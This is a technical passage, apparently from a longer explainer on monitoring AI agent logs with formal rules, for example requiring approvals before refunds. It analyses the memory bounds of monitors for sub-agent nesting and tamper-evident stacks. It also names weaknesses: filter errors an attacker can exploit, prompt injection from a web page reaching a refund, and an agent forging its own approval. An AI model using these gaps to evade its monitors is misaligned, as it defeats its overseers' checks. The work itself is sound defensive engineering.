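The approval of order 18 was 25 hours old when the refund came. Rows leave the table through revocation or old age, so its size depends on how many approvals are live at once. R3 has no such exits. Nothing ever undoes a lookup, and R3 sets no time limit, so every account stays in its table for good. (At least the ages don't grow, because the algorithm stops counting once a larger age would make no difference.)

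MonPoly does not accept every rule. It searches for violations, so the shop writes R3 as "a refund to account a, and no earlier lookup that returned a". The second half alone would not work, because infinitely many possible accounts have never appeared in a lookup, and no table can list them. The first half solves this by limiting the check to the refunded account. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, describe how the formula is checked for this problem before monitoring starts. In one of their examples, a manager must approve each published report within six days. If the violation is written as "report r came out, and manager m did not approve it in time", MonPoly rejects it, because infinitely many names fit in place of m. Writing the second half as "no manager approved r in time" avoids this problem.

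The 2008 paper also describes a version that represents infinite sets by automata, which removes the restriction. MonPoly uses finite tables because the automata make monitoring considerably slower.

Rules about the future need a time limit. MonPoly accepts "a confirmation within 24 hours" but rejects a plain "eventually a confirmation", because it might have to wait forever. Even with a limit, it doesn't evaluate a refund until it has read the next 24 hours of events. This is fine for an audit, but a gate can't wait that long, so the rules at a gate should be about the past.

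Basin and colleagues prove in the 2008 paper that the total number of rows in the tables stays below a polynomial in the number of different data values seen so far. The degree of the polynomial is the number of columns in the widest table. For example, if the shop tightened R3 so that the account had to belong to the order, the monitor would store pairs of orders and accounts. The number of pairs could in theory reach the square of the number of values, although a real log adds only one pair per lookup result.

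The proof requires a limit on how many consecutive entries share a timestamp, a condition that is easy to overlook in agent logs. If the clock ticks once a second and parallel tools produce 10,000 entries within one tick, a monitor checking a rule about the near future may have to keep an unfinished result for each entry until the next tick. Without a limit on entries per tick, memory use has no limit either, even if the same few data values recur.

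MonPoly has checked very large logs, though not from agents. In a case study with Google, Basin and colleagues used it to check policies on more than 26 billion events from two years, about 0.4 terabytes. They split the log into slices and ran a separate copy of MonPoly on each, so the figure reflects how well the work can be divided, not how much one copy can handle. R3 would be easy to divide because all events about one account can go to the same copy, but R4 would be harder to split because it limits total refunds across the whole shop.

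All these bounds apply to the algorithm, and a program can still implement a correct algorithm wrongly. VeriMon addresses this problem. Kekatos and colleagues describe it as a version of MonPoly's core with a correctness proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. They recommend it for teams that need that assurance.

### Decision diagrams and exact forgetting

DejaVu, another first-order monitor, applies the one-bit update from R1 to whole sets. After each event, it updates the set of orders with a standing approval by removing those the event revokes, then adding those the event approves. *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, by Havelund, Peled and Ulus, describes a compact way to store these sets.

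DejaVu numbers data values in the order they first appear. If the first three files that a program opens are a, b and c, they get the binary codes 000, 001 and 010. The set containing a and c can then be described as the codes whose first and last bits are 0. A binary decision diagram, or BDD, stores such descriptions as a flow chart that tests one bit at a time and ends in "yes" or "no", with identical parts merged. To form the complement of a set, the monitor swaps "yes" and "no" at the ends. The spare codes stand for values that haven't appeared yet, so the complement includes those too, and DejaVu can accept "not" in places where MonPoly can't. Unlike MonPoly, the original DejaVu didn't support time limits or arithmetic on data.

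The saving depends on the sets having some regularity. The counting argument for R3 applies to every encoding, including BDDs, so some sets of accounts won't compress. DejaVu also needs a separate table to find the code for each name.

A better way to save memory is to delete data that can no longer affect a verdict. Havelund and Peled, in *BDDs on the Run*, consider the rule that a program may write only to a file that is currently open. Writing to a closed file violates this rule just as writing to a never-opened file does, so the monitor can delete its record of a file once the program closes it. If at most N files are ever open at the same time, the monitor needs room for only N files, however many the program opens in total.

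DejaVu finds these cases automatically. It reserves a single code, all 1s, to represent every value not yet seen. It can discard an old value if that value relates to all the other stored values in the same way as the reserved code does. In one example, the monitor has two bits per file, which leaves three usable codes. Three files open and close, and the first opens again under its old code. When a fourth file opens, no code is free, so the monitor checks for values it can discard, finds closed files that look like unseen ones, and reuses one of their codes. This check can be slow for rules with several variables, and Havelund and Peled suggest running it only occasionally or when codes run short.

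At the refund desk, the monitor can delete an order from memory when somebody revokes its approval. It must keep the order after a refund, because R1 as written allows a second refund under the same approval. If each approval covered only one refund, the monitor could delete the approval once the agent had used it. Memory would then depend only on the number of unused approvals, and the rule would probably be closer to what the shop wants.

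### Time windows

R4 allows at most three refunds in any hour. To check it, a monitor needs to store only the times of the last three refunds. When a new refund arrives, the monitor compares its time with the oldest of the three. If they are less than an hour apart, four refunds have occurred within an hour, and R4 is broken. Otherwise the new time replaces the oldest.

Suppose a rule allows at most three refunds an hour, and refunds happen at 10:00, 10:20, 10:50 and 11:05. At 11:05 the oldest stored time is 10:00, which is 65 minutes earlier, so there is no violation. The checker then replaces 10:00 with 11:05. Another refund at 11:10 breaks the rule because it comes only 50 minutes after 10:20, now the oldest stored time. In general, checking "at most m an hour" requires storing m timestamps, no matter how many other events the trace contains.

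As with R1, a gate should count only completed refunds. Otherwise, if an agent retried every ten minutes, its own blocked attempts would keep it at the limit.

Checking a limit on the amount refunded takes much more memory than checking a limit on the number of refunds. Suppose the shop allows at most 1,500 euros in refunds in any hour, and the agent pays one refund every minute for an hour, each of either 10 or 20 euros. The monitor has to store the individual amounts, not just the running total, because it must subtract each refund from the total as that refund leaves the one-hour window.

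A counting argument shows that this is unavoidable. If two such hours differ in at least one refund, there is a last minute in which they differ. Once everything before that minute has left the window, the two totals differ by 10 euros, because all later refunds are the same. A further refund of the right size then takes the larger total over the limit and leaves the smaller one exactly at it, so a monitor with the same state for both hours would get one of them wrong. There are 2⁶⁰ possible hours, so an exact monitor needs at least 60 bits, one for each refund in the window. This kind of memory depends on the event rate, so with twice as many refunds an hour, the monitor would need twice as many bits.

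*Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) extended the logic behind MonPoly to sums and similar calculations over data. The 2017 tool paper uses the example of a 10,000-dollar limit on each user's withdrawals over 30 days. Alice withdraws 6,000 on day 10 and 6,000 on day 30, and MonPoly reports her total of 12,000. Charlie withdraws 2,000 on day 20 and 9,000 on day 60, which is allowed because the withdrawals don't fall within the same 30 days. The formula must include each withdrawal's position in the log because MonPoly works with sets, in which identical entries count as one. Without the positions, Alice's two withdrawals would merge into a single 6,000 and MonPoly would miss the violation.

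The monitor can limit how much its memory use depends on the event rate by storing one subtotal for all refunds with the same timestamp, since they leave the window together. If timestamps are in whole seconds, an hour needs at most 3,600 subtotals, however many refunds the agent pays, and the total is still exact. Only the number of digits in each subtotal grows with the number of refunds. With timestamps in milliseconds, the same hour could need 3.6 million subtotals.

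Stronger results exist for rules without data. Basin and colleagues cite monitors for logics that put time limits on the temporal operators, and the memory these monitors use is almost independent of the event rate. For example, a monitor checking "an alarm within the last hour" only has to store the time of the latest alarm, since every earlier alarm leaves the window sooner. In 2017, Basin and colleagues left open whether the results would extend to rules with data. The money limit suggests that amounts will remain difficult.

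MonPoly also saves time on sliding windows, by combining stored sets in an order that needs as few union operations as possible.

### Equations between streams

Temporal logic gives true or false, but a shop may want to know how many refunds the agent has paid per lookup. Stream languages, of which Lola, RTLola and TeSSLa are the best known, can calculate this. A stream is a sequence of values, one for each event or moment, and the user writes equations that define new streams from existing ones. For example:

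```
refunds[k] = refunds[k-1] + (1 if event k is a refund, otherwise 0)
lookups[k] = lookups[k-1] + (1 if event k is a lookup, otherwise 0)
alarm[k]   = refunds[k] > 2 × lookups[k]
```

Both counts start at 0. After the ten events of the refund desk, each is 1 and the alarm is false. No formula of temporal logic without data can express this alarm, because its monitor would have a fixed number of states and the gap between refunds and lookups can grow beyond any fixed number. In the stream version, the counts are numbers that take more digits as the trace grows, but a 64-bit counter is large enough for any trace an agent will produce.

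The equations extend the update for R1, in which s(k) also depends on the current event and on s(k − 1). As Sánchez (2021) explains in *Nested Monitors*, stream monitoring separates the order in which values depend on each other from the operations on them, so an algorithm designed for true and false can work with numbers or other data. He adds monitors that call other monitors. The outer monitor passes a slice of the events to an inner one and uses the result in its own equations, and memory still stays bounded. His examples include analyzing electrocardiograms.

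The main advantage for memory is that a compiler can often work out the limit before the run from how far back each equation refers. A reference to position k − 1 means that one old value must be stored, and a reference to k − 3 means three. For example, R4 is broken whenever t[k] − t[k−3] is less than an hour, where t is the stream of refund times. The compiler can determine from the "3" that three stored times are enough, which agrees with the argument above.

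Equations can also refer to some future values. If an equation uses the value at position k + 1, the monitor delays its answer by one event and stores what it needs in the meantime. But if a stream depends on its own later values, as in `x[k] = x[k+1] or y[k]`, the monitor may have to wait until the trace ends, so there is no fixed limit on the delay or the memory needed. A compiler can detect such a loop in the equations and reject it.

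RTLola adds real-time windows. It can compute the total refunds of the last hour once a minute by storing only 60 subtotals, one for each minute. It needs less memory than the lower bound for the money limit because it checks the total at fewer moments. Suppose the agent refunds 800 euros at 10:00:30 and another 800 at 11:00:20. The refunds are less than an hour apart and together break the limit of 1,500 euros. The check at 11:00 comes before the second refund, and by the check at 11:01 the first one has left the window, so RTLola misses the violation. The shop could close this gap by lowering the limit a little or checking a window of 61 minutes, but this would cause some false alarms.

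A compiler's limit counts values, so it does little to limit memory use if a single value can be arbitrarily large. For example, a stream whose value is the set of all accounts seen so far needs only one old value, but that value grows with every new account. Kekatos and colleagues consider TeSSLa and RTLola strong on numerical calculations and weaker on rules that match arbitrary payees across events. That is a reason for a shop with all six rules to use MonPoly for R3 and a stream language for rates and totals.

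### Trading accuracy for memory

If a team doesn't have enough memory for an exact monitor, it can accept some wrong verdicts, but it matters a good deal whether those are false alarms or missed violations.

A Bloom filter stores an approximate set. It consists of a long row of bits, all 0 at first, and several hash functions, each of which turns an account name into a position in the row. When a lookup returns an account, the monitor sets the bits at all of that account's positions to 1. Before a refund, the monitor checks whether all of the account's bits are 1. An account that a lookup returned always passes, but one that no lookup returned can also pass if its bits were all set to 1 for other accounts.

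For n accounts and an error rate p, the filter needs about

n · ln(1/p) / (ln 2)²

bits. For a million accounts and an error rate of 1%, this is 9.6 million bits, or about 1.2 megabytes, with seven hash functions. By the time the filter holds all million accounts, roughly 52% of its bits are 1, and the chance that seven independent positions all contain 1 is 0.52⁷, or about 1%.

R3 raises an alarm when a refund's account is *not* in the set, so a filter error can hide a violation but cannot cause a false alarm. About one in a hundred refunds to unknown accounts would go unnoticed, assuming nobody chooses the account to exploit the filter. An attacker who knows the hash functions can test account numbers on his own computer and will find one that passes after about a hundred attempts, so the hash functions should depend on a secret key.

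The other common approximation is to evict old entries, such as by keeping only the 10,000 most recent accounts. Every account still in the table did appear in a lookup, so the monitor never misses a violation of R3. But if a lookup returned an account long ago and the monitor has since evicted it, a legitimate refund raises a false alarm. DejaVu's forgetting, by contrast, removes an entry only when no later verdict can depend on it.

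For a rule that *forbids* repetition, the errors go the other way:

| Approximation | R3: the account must have come up before | No order may be refunded twice |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter | misses some violations | raises some false alarms |
| Eviction of old entries | raises some false alarms | misses some violations |

For R3, eviction looks like the better choice at a gate. A false alarm requires one more lookup, after which the account is back in the table and the refund can go ahead, while a missed violation may send money to a stranger. For the ban on double refunds, the Bloom filter is safer for the same reason, although a person may have to clear the false alarms, because repeating the lookup won't remove an order from the filter. The shop should first check whether it needs either of them, since with a fixed list of a million accounts, the exact monitor takes 125 kilobytes, about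 a tenth of the size of the Bloom filter.

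## Proofs about nesting: sub-agents, calls and returns

Under R5, an approval counts only within the sub-agent that obtained it. A monitor checking this rule must track which agent is acting and which approvals belong to it, and must recover the parent's approvals when a sub-agent returns. A monitor that treats the trace as a flat sequence has nowhere to store this information, so the usual solution is to add a stack. There are proofs of how large the stack has to be. They assume that the log records every start and end, and that a parent waits for its sub-agent to finish. The second assumption is needed because sub-agents that run at the same time can overlap in ways that one stack can't represent.

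### Calls, returns and a stack

A nested word is a sequence of events with links from calls to their returns. The model comes from *Adding Nesting Structure to Words* (Alur and Madhusudan, 2006). *The (Nested) Word Problem* (Henry, 2013) lists the conditions on the links: each link goes forward in time, no event has more than one link, and links never cross. In the refund desk's trace, the links join event 1 to event 10, event 3 to event 6, and event 7 to event 9. A call without a return is *pending*. If the trace stops after event 4, the calls to main and to the refunder are both pending.

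The log only needs to mark each event as a call, a return or neither. It doesn't have to store which return belongs to which call, because a return can only belong to the most recent call that is still open.

A monitor with a fixed number of states can't find these links if there is no limit on depth. Suppose it has 100 states. Traces with 0 to 100 open calls make 101 cases, so at least two cases share a state. Say these are 3 and 7 open calls. After three returns, every agent has finished in the first trace and four are still open in the second, but the monitor is in the same state in both. A counter would solve this problem, though it would not be enough for R5, where each open agent has its own approvals.

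A visibly pushdown automaton has a finite set of states and a stack. When it reads a call, it pushes one symbol onto the stack. When it reads a return, it removes the top symbol and can use it to choose the next state. Any other event can change only the state. The event's type alone determines whether the automaton pushes, pops or does neither, whereas an ordinary pushdown automaton can push or pop at any event.

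This restriction makes rules easy to combine. Two visibly pushdown automata that read the same trace push and pop at the same events, so they can share one stack whose entries are pairs. Henry lists "and", "or" and "not" among the operations on visibly pushdown rules that always produce another visibly pushdown rule. With ordinary pushdown automata, "and" can fail, because one automaton may push when the other pops. Older work may use another name for the model, since *Complexity of Input-Driven Pushdown Automata* describes the 2004 version as a reintroduction of input-driven pushdown automata.

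### Saving and restoring the approval bit

To check R5 for order 17, the monitor stores one bit for the current agent, which is true if that agent has obtained an approval. It updates the bit as follows:

- at a call, it pushes the bit onto the stack and resets it to false;
- at an approval, it sets the bit to true;
- at a return, it removes the top bit from the stack and makes it the current bit again;
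- at a refund, it reports a violation if the bit is false.

The refund desk then looks like this:

```
event                    bit      stack (top first)
(1)  call main           false    false
(2)  lookup              false    false
(3)  call refunder       false    false, false
(4)  approve 17          true     false, false
(5)  refund 17 to A      true     false, false    no violation
(6)  return refunder     false    false
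(7)  call mailer         false    false, false
(8)  confirm 17          false    false, false
(9)  return mailer       false    false
(10) return main         false    empty
```

If main itself refunded order 17 after event 6, it would break R5, because the approval belonged to the refunder. R1 would allow this refund, since nobody had revoked the approval.

R5 doesn't replace R1 either. Suppose main obtains the approval and then calls a fraud checker, which revokes it. The monitor for R1 has a single bit for the whole trace, while the monitor for R5 saves and restores its bit:

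```
event              R1 bit   R5 bit   R5 stack
call main          false    false    false
approve 17         true     true     false
call checker       true     false    true, false
revoke 17          false    false    true, false
return checker     false    true     false
refund 17          R1 violated, R5 obeyed
```

Restoring the old bit also undoes any change the sub-agent made to it. This is right for approvals that should end with the sub-agent, but wrong for revocations that should outlast it. Whoever writes the rules has to decide whether each fact belongs to one agent or to the whole session.

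### Why depth d needs d bits

Every exact monitor for R5 needs at least one bit per open agent. Suppose there are d agents, each of which calls the next. Before making its call, each agent either obtains an approval for order 17 or doesn't, and the last agent has the same choice. This gives 2ᵈ possible histories, none of which contains a refund yet.

Suppose a monitor ends up in the same state after two different histories. They differ at some agent, say the third, which has an approval in one history but not in the other. Let all the agents below the third return, and then let the third refund order 17. R5 allows the refund in one history and forbids it in the other. As with the accounts in R3, a monitor in the same state for both must get one of them wrong. It therefore needs 2ᵈ states, which take d bits to store. The stack method also uses d bits, plus the few that record the stack's height.

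With many orders, each stack entry, or *frame*, holds the set of orders that one agent has had approved. Most of these sets will be empty or small, so memory use depends mainly on the number of approvals that open agents hold.

A small change to the rule can remove the need for a stack. Suppose an approval also covers every sub-agent that the approved agent calls, directly or indirectly, and nobody can revoke it. Once an agent at depth 2 has an approval, everything that runs below it has one too, until the agent at depth 2 returns. The monitor needs only the current depth and the depth at which the approval began:

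```
call main           depth 1   no approval
call coordinator    depth 2   no approval
approve 17          depth 2   approval began at 2
call payer          depth 3   approval began at 2
refund 17           depth 3   approval began at 2    no violation
return payer        depth 2   approval began at 2
return coordinator  depth 1   no approval
```

At a depth of 1,000, this takes two ten-bit numbers instead of 1,000 bits. A second approval at a deeper level changes nothing, because the older one outlasts it.

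The condition on revocations matters because, if a sub-agent could cancel an inherited approval for only itself and its own sub-agents, the open agents could again have any pattern of approved and not approved. The proof above would then apply, and the monitor would need d bits. A revocation that cancels the approval for every agent does not cause this problem, because the monitor can delete the stored depth.

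### Rules that step over a sub-agent

Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan, in *A Temporal Logic of Nested Calls and Returns*, extend temporal logic to rules of this kind. Their logic, CaRet, has three ways to move from one event to another:

- the *global* step goes to the next event in the trace;
- the *abstract* step goes from a call to its matching return, and from any other event to the next event, unless that event is a return, in which case there is no abstract step;
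- the *caller* step goes back to the innermost call that is still open.

From event 2 of the refund desk, the abstract steps lead to events 3, 6, 7 and 9, then stop because event 10 is a return. These are main's own events, with each sub-agent reduced to its call and its return. From event 5, the caller steps lead to event 3 and then to event 1, which shows which agents are open at event 5.

The abstract step can express conditions on the state when a sub-agent returns. For example, the shop may require that if an order is locked when main calls the refunder, it is also locked when the refunder returns. In CaRet, the rule is that whenever an event calls the refunder and the order is locked, the order is also locked at the abstract next event, which is the refunder's return. Ordinary temporal logic can't express this for unlimited nesting, because it can't match calls to their returns at every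 depth.

Caller steps suit rules about which agent started which. An example in the CaRet paper requires that module A run only under module B, with no call to module C in between. A shop could use the same formula to let the refunder start only under an agent that a person launched, with no web-browsing agent between them. This rule would prevent an instruction hidden in a web page from leading directly to a refund through a chain of sub-agents.

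Some rules cover everything that happens during one call, including the work of sub-agents. In *First-Order and Temporal Logics for Nested Words*, Alur, Arenas and colleagues extend CaRet with a "within" operator, which evaluates a formula on one part of the trace as if that part were the whole trace.

### Monitoring CaRet rules about the past

*Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties - This Time With Calls and Returns* (Roşu, Chen and Ball, 2007) turns this idea into a monitor for rules about the past. Its logic, ptCaRet, has two versions of each past operator. The concrete version covers every earlier event, while the abstract version reduces each finished sub-agent to its call and return and leaves out the events between them.

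The monitor extends the method from *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, which stores one bit for each temporal operator. Bits for concrete operators stay in the monitor's local state across calls and returns. The monitor pushes bits for abstract operators onto the stack when a procedure begins and restores them when it ends. A rule with *c* concrete operators and *a* abstract ones therefore needs *c* bits of local state and *a* bits for each stack frame. With two abstract operators and 30 open agents, the stack holds 60 bits, however many events the trace contains.

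In the fraud checker example, R1 uses a concrete *since*. R5, as the shop worded it, needs an abstract *since* plus a condition that the approval came after the current agent started. An abstract *since* skips agents that have finished but still includes the earlier events of agents that are open, so without this condition a sub-agent would inherit its parent's approval.

*Instrumenting C programs with Nested Word Monitors*, by Chaudhuri and Alur, applies the same pattern to real software. Their tool, Pal, inserts monitoring code before and after chosen procedure calls in a C program. The code before the call copies the monitor's state into a local variable of the calling procedure, and the code after the call copies it back. The monitor doesn't need its own stack because the program already keeps local variables on its call stack. A harness that holds a record for each open sub-agent could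 similarly store the approval bits in that record.

They tried Pal on fcron, a Linux program that runs scheduled commands and had a known security hole. One of its procedures opened a secret file to check a user's permissions and forgot to close it. Control then returned to the main program, which started another program whose name an attacker could change. The attacker's program could read the secret file because it was still open. The monitor allowed the checking procedure to open the file but required the file to be closed by the time the procedure returned, and a few random tests found the violation. A similar failure would be an agent giving a sub-agent a password, the sub-agent leaving it in a shared file, and the agent carrying on.

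Some rules about sub-agents can be checked without a stack. Chaudhuri and Alur contrast "no sensitive operation while an untrusted procedure is open" with "no sensitive operation once an untrusted procedure has ever run". For the second rule, the monitor needs only one bit, which it sets when an untrusted procedure first runs and never resets. The second rule is also stricter, and it is probably safer for agents because an untrusted sub-agent's output stays in its parent's conversation after the sub-agent finishes.

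### Verdicts while a call is still open

In an unfinished trace, some calls have no return yet. This doesn't affect R5, which depends only on the past, so the monitor can check each refund immediately. Conditions on a sub-agent's return are harder to check, and the shop first has to decide what should happen if the sub-agent never returns.

Alur and colleagues distinguish two versions. *Total correctness* requires the sub-agent to return and the condition to hold when it does. *Partial correctness* requires only that the condition holds if the sub-agent returns. For the rule about locked orders, the verdicts are these:

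| Situation | Must return, with the order locked | If it returns, the order must be locked |
|---|---|---|
| Call still open | currently violated | currently satisfied |
| Returned, order locked | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| Returned, order unlocked | permanently violated | permanently violated |
| Session over, call still open | violated | satisfied |

Total and partial correctness differ most when a sub-agent crashes. Under total correctness, the crash is a violation, while under partial correctness, the trace passes even though the outcome of the order is unknown. Total correctness seems better for an audit, but a gate should not block on "currently violated", because every call would trigger it.

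The provisional verdicts for open calls follow *Impartiality and Anticipation for Monitoring of Visibly Context-free Properties*, by Decker, Leucker and Thoma, which extends the four verdicts for ordinary temporal logic to CaRet. The paper treats an agent's return as the definite end of that agent's own events, so a return can settle a verdict that would otherwise stay provisional.

R2, which requires every refund to be confirmed later, has no bad prefix. Suppose the shop requires the *same agent* that pays a refund to confirm it before returning. The refund desk breaks this rule because the refunder pays and the mailer confirms. The violation becomes permanent at event 6, when the refunder returns, so the return acts as a deadline without needing a clock. If the refunder never returned, the rule would stay currently violated.

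For ordinary temporal logic, Barringer and colleagues rewrite the formula at each event, and it stays within a fixed size. With nested calls and returns, it no longer does. Decker and colleagues point out that the rewritten formulas can take infinitely many forms, because they have to encode the stack. Their monitor uses an actual stack instead. At a call, it pushes whatever the trace must satisfy after the return. At the return, it pops these requirements and checks them together with the current ones. Each frame also holds the combined provisional verdict on everything waiting in the stack, so the monitor can report after each event without reading the frames further down.

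Later events can never overturn this monitor's final verdict, but the verdict may come late, as a rewriting monitor's does in the opt-out example. Suppose the refunder must return and must message the customer before returning. If the customer opts out of messages first, the monitor might not report the violation until the refunder returns.

To reach a verdict as early as possible, Decker and colleagues check after each event whether any continuation can still satisfy the rule. The answer depends on the monitor's state and the entire stack. A finite automaton can find it by reading the stack from one end to the other, but repeating this at every event would be slow for deep stacks. Decker and colleagues therefore store the automaton's progress in each frame. Adding a frame takes one more step of the automaton, and a return restores the progress saved in the frame below. A second copy of this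 check runs on the negated rule to detect when every continuation satisfies the original rule.

Building these monitors can take a long time, although it happens before the agent starts. In the worst case, the time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula for the monitor with four verdicts, which covers only rules about the future, and triply exponential for the monitor with the earliest verdicts, which covers all of CaRet. Decker and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how close ordinary rules come to these limits. For a gate, rules about the past are again easier to use, because ptCaRet needs only a few bits per frame and its verdict on each event is final.

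### Memory depends on height

Filiot, Gauwin and colleagues note in *Streamability of Nested Word Transductions* (2019) that even checking whether calls and returns match takes memory that depends on the trace's height, or how deeply its calls nest. They distinguish the current height, which counts the calls open now, from the maximum height so far. R5's stack depends on the current height, so it shrinks whenever a sub-agent returns. If main starts a million sub-agents one after another, and none of them starts its own, the monitor never needs more than two bits for one order.

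If the harness limits the depth, the memory is bounded in the strict sense. Filiot and colleagues turn a visibly pushdown machine into a finite one by treating each combination of state and stack as a single state. With at most five open agents and one approval bit for each, R5 has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 states. The number roughly doubles with each extra level, but a program can store the five bits directly without listing the states.

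An audit may need more than a verdict, such as a list of all refunds by sub-agents that later reported an error. The monitor has to hold each refund until the sub-agent returns, because the sub-agent might still succeed. *Streaming enumeration on nested documents* (Muñoz and Riveros, 2020) gives an algorithm for such queries. For a fixed query, the algorithm spends constant time on each event and can list the results so far at any moment, taking time proportional to the size of each result. Muñoz and Riveros bound its memory use in terms of nesting depth and output size, and prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

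### Checking brackets with less memory

A checker that makes random choices can use less memory to check one nested rule, that every return must name the agent that was called. If "return mailer" closes "call refunder", somebody may have merged or altered the log incorrectly. Checking this rule is the problem of matching brackets of several kinds, such as ( ) and [ ].

With one kind of bracket, a counter is enough, and it takes about log n bits for n events. With two kinds, Magniez, Mathieu and Nayak note that an exact checker that reads the trace once and makes no random choices needs memory proportional to n if the nesting may be as deep as the trace is long (*Recognizing Well-Parenthesized Expressions in the Streaming Model*, 2014). More than two kinds aren't much harder, because a program can number the kinds and write each number in binary, with one kind of bracket for 0 and the other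 for 1.

Their randomised checker reads the trace once and uses on the order of √(n log n) bits. Ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 4,500 bits for a million events, while a plain stack could grow to 500,000 bits. The checker compresses stretches of its stack into single numbers. Each call adds a term that depends on its kind, its depth and a random choice, and the matching return subtracts it. Once all the calls in a stretch have ended, the number is zero if every return matched the kind of its call, and almost certainly nonzero otherwise.

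One number for the entire trace would not work. In the sequence

```
( ] [ )
```

both pairs are wrong, but all the brackets are at the same depth, so the second error cancels the first. The checker therefore only combines calls at different depths.

Magniez and colleagues prove that a correct trace always passes, and that an incorrect one passes with probability at most 1/nᶜ, where n is the number of events and the user chooses the constant c. With a million events and c = 1, that is one in a million. This bound assumes that the trace's length is known in advance. If it isn't, the user can still set the chance of a miss to any chosen level, but that chance no longer falls as the trace grows. The probability comes from the checker's random choices, so the guarantee covers every trace, even a forged one, as long as the forger can't see those choices.

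This kind of error is acceptable in an audit, because every alarm is real and misses can be made very rare. The checker is less suitable for a gate, since it may detect a wrong return only after a whole stretch of calls has ended.

Reading a finished log more than once helps little if every pass goes forward. Jain and Nayak (2010), in *The space complexity of recognizing well-parenthesized expressions in the streaming model*, prove that T forward passes over a log of n events need at least on the order of √n/T bits of memory. But one forward pass and one backward pass need only about (log n)² bits, or 400 for a million events, ignoring constant factors. The backward pass checks every pair of brackets that the compression leaves unchecked in the forward pass.

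For most agent traces, though, the ordinary stack is better than any of these methods. A trace with a million events and five levels of nesting needs a stack with five entries. The randomised methods save memory only if agents nest thousands of levels deep.

They also don't help with R5. In bracket matching, the return repeats the name from the call, so the checker only has to compare the two. In R5, the return doesn't show whether the parent had an approval, so the monitor has to recover that bit from its own memory for whichever agent makes the next refund. By a standard bound on recovering one bit out of d, this takes about 0.92 · d bits, even if the monitor may be wrong 1% of the time.

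### Distinguishing valid traces from very invalid ones

A checker can use much less memory if it is allowed to pass nearly valid traces. *Streaming Property Testing of Visibly Pushdown Languages* (François, Magniez and colleagues, 2015) constructs such a checker for any rule that a visibly pushdown automaton can express. It always accepts a valid trace and, with high probability, rejects a trace that is *far* from valid, but it gives no guarantee for traces in between.

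A trace's distance from validity is the number of events one would have to insert or delete to make it valid. A call and its return must be inserted or deleted together. A trace of n events is far from valid if this takes more than εn changes, where the user chooses ε. The method also assumes that all calls and returns match. A simple counter can check this beforehand if returns don't have to name the calls they close.

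For R5, this is the wrong kind of error. Suppose a trace has a million events and ε is 1%. A trace with one unapproved refund is one deletion away from a valid trace, and a trace with 10,000 unapproved refunds is at most 10,000 deletions away, or 1% of its events. Neither counts as far from valid, so the checker may accept both. A shop therefore couldn't use it to audit payments, and could at most use it to show that a large archive broadly follows the expected format.

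The upper limit on memory can also be far larger than the trace itself. It grows with the sixth power of log n, which is far slower than n for very long traces, but for an automaton with m states it also contains the factors m⁵, 2 to the power 3m², and 1/ε⁴. With two states, a million events and ε = 1%, the formula gives about 10²¹ before constant factors, vastly more than it takes to store the trace. The actual algorithm may need less than this limit, but the proof doesn't guarantee any saving at this size.

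### Keeping the stack in untrusted storage

The monitor can give exact verdicts with little memory of its own if it stores the stack elsewhere. Somebody could then change "not approved" to "approved" in the stored stack, but a chain of hashes makes such changes detectable.

The monitor keeps the current bit and one hash, called *top*, in memory that nobody else can write to. At each call, it does the following:

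- it builds a frame from the current bit and the current value of top, and sends the frame to storage;
- it replaces top with the hash of that frame;
- it resets the bit to false.

At a return, the monitor fetches the latest frame and computes its hash. If the result differs from top, somebody has altered the storage, and the monitor blocks further actions. If it is equal, the monitor takes the old bit and the old value of top from the frame. For a main agent that obtains an approval and then calls the fraud checker, this gives:

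```
event             frame in storage          bit      top
call main         frame 1: false, start     false    h1 = hash(frame 1)
approve 17                                  true     h1
call checker      frame 2: true, h1         false    h2 = hash(frame 2)
return checker    (frame 2 comes back)      true     h1
```

Suppose someone changes frame 1 while the fraud checker runs. Frame 2 still contains h1, and the monitor holds h2, so it can verify frame 2. When main returns, the altered frame 1 no longer hashes to h1, so the monitor detects the change. Substituting an old frame with different contents fails for the same reason.

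With a common 256-bit hash, the monitor needs 257 bits for one order, at any depth. This is consistent with the proof that R5 needs d bits, because those bits still exist in storage and the monitor only has to verify them. The method assumes that nobody can alter the monitor's own memory or find two different frames with the same hash, and that the monitor stops the agent if a frame is missing or wrong. Whoever controls the storage can therefore halt the agent but can't get a false approval accepted.

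The hashed stack is a simple case of memory checking, which Blum and colleagues introduced in the 1990s. *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead* (Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa) describes a user who has a small amount of trusted storage and keeps a large memory on an unreliable server. With high probability, each request returns either the correct value or a failure report. Blum and colleagues also built checkers for stacks and queues, though according to Fischlin (1997) they used a different family of hash functions.

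Hash chains work well for stacks because the monitor adds and removes frames at the same end. Fischlin explains that a similar chained code doesn't suit a queue, where items enter at one end and leave at the other. The newest item's code depends on all earlier items, so removing the oldest would require reading the rest again. The refund times for R4 form a queue, but there are only three, so the monitor can keep them in its own memory.

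R3's list of accounts is harder to move to untrusted storage, because the monitor may need any entry at any time. Boyle and colleagues prove that the overhead of checking a general memory grows roughly with the logarithm of its size. A tree of hashes over a million accounts has about 20 levels, so each access involves about 20 hashes instead of one.

Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues connect memory checking with bracket matching. A record of what goes into and comes out of a stack is a sequence of brackets, in which each value that comes out must match the one that went in. Their checkers are passive, meaning they only read this record and don't add hashes or other data to the storage.

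A hashed stack is useful when each frame holds a large table of approvals, or when the monitor has to save its state to disk and reload it after a restart. If a coding agent can write to that disk, the hash chain prevents it from giving itself an approval, as long as the top hash is stored somewhere the agent can't reach. A stack with five levels and one bit per level doesn't need hashing to save memory.

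## Proofs about imperfect logs: parallel agents, late, missing and altered events

The proofs so far assume a complete log in the right order, and those about nesting also assume that a parent waits for its sub-agent. Real logs often break these assumptions because sub-agents run at the same time, entries arrive late or never, and somebody may edit the file afterwards. We can still prove much about such logs, but the monitor usually has to store more, wait longer or leave some verdicts open.

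### Two refunders at once

Suppose main starts two refunders for the same complaint and doesn't wait for either:

```
(1) main         call refunder 1
(2) main         call refunder 2
(3) refunder 1   approve 17
(4) refunder 2   refund 17
(5) refunder 1   refund 17
(6) refunder 1   return
(7) refunder 2   return
```

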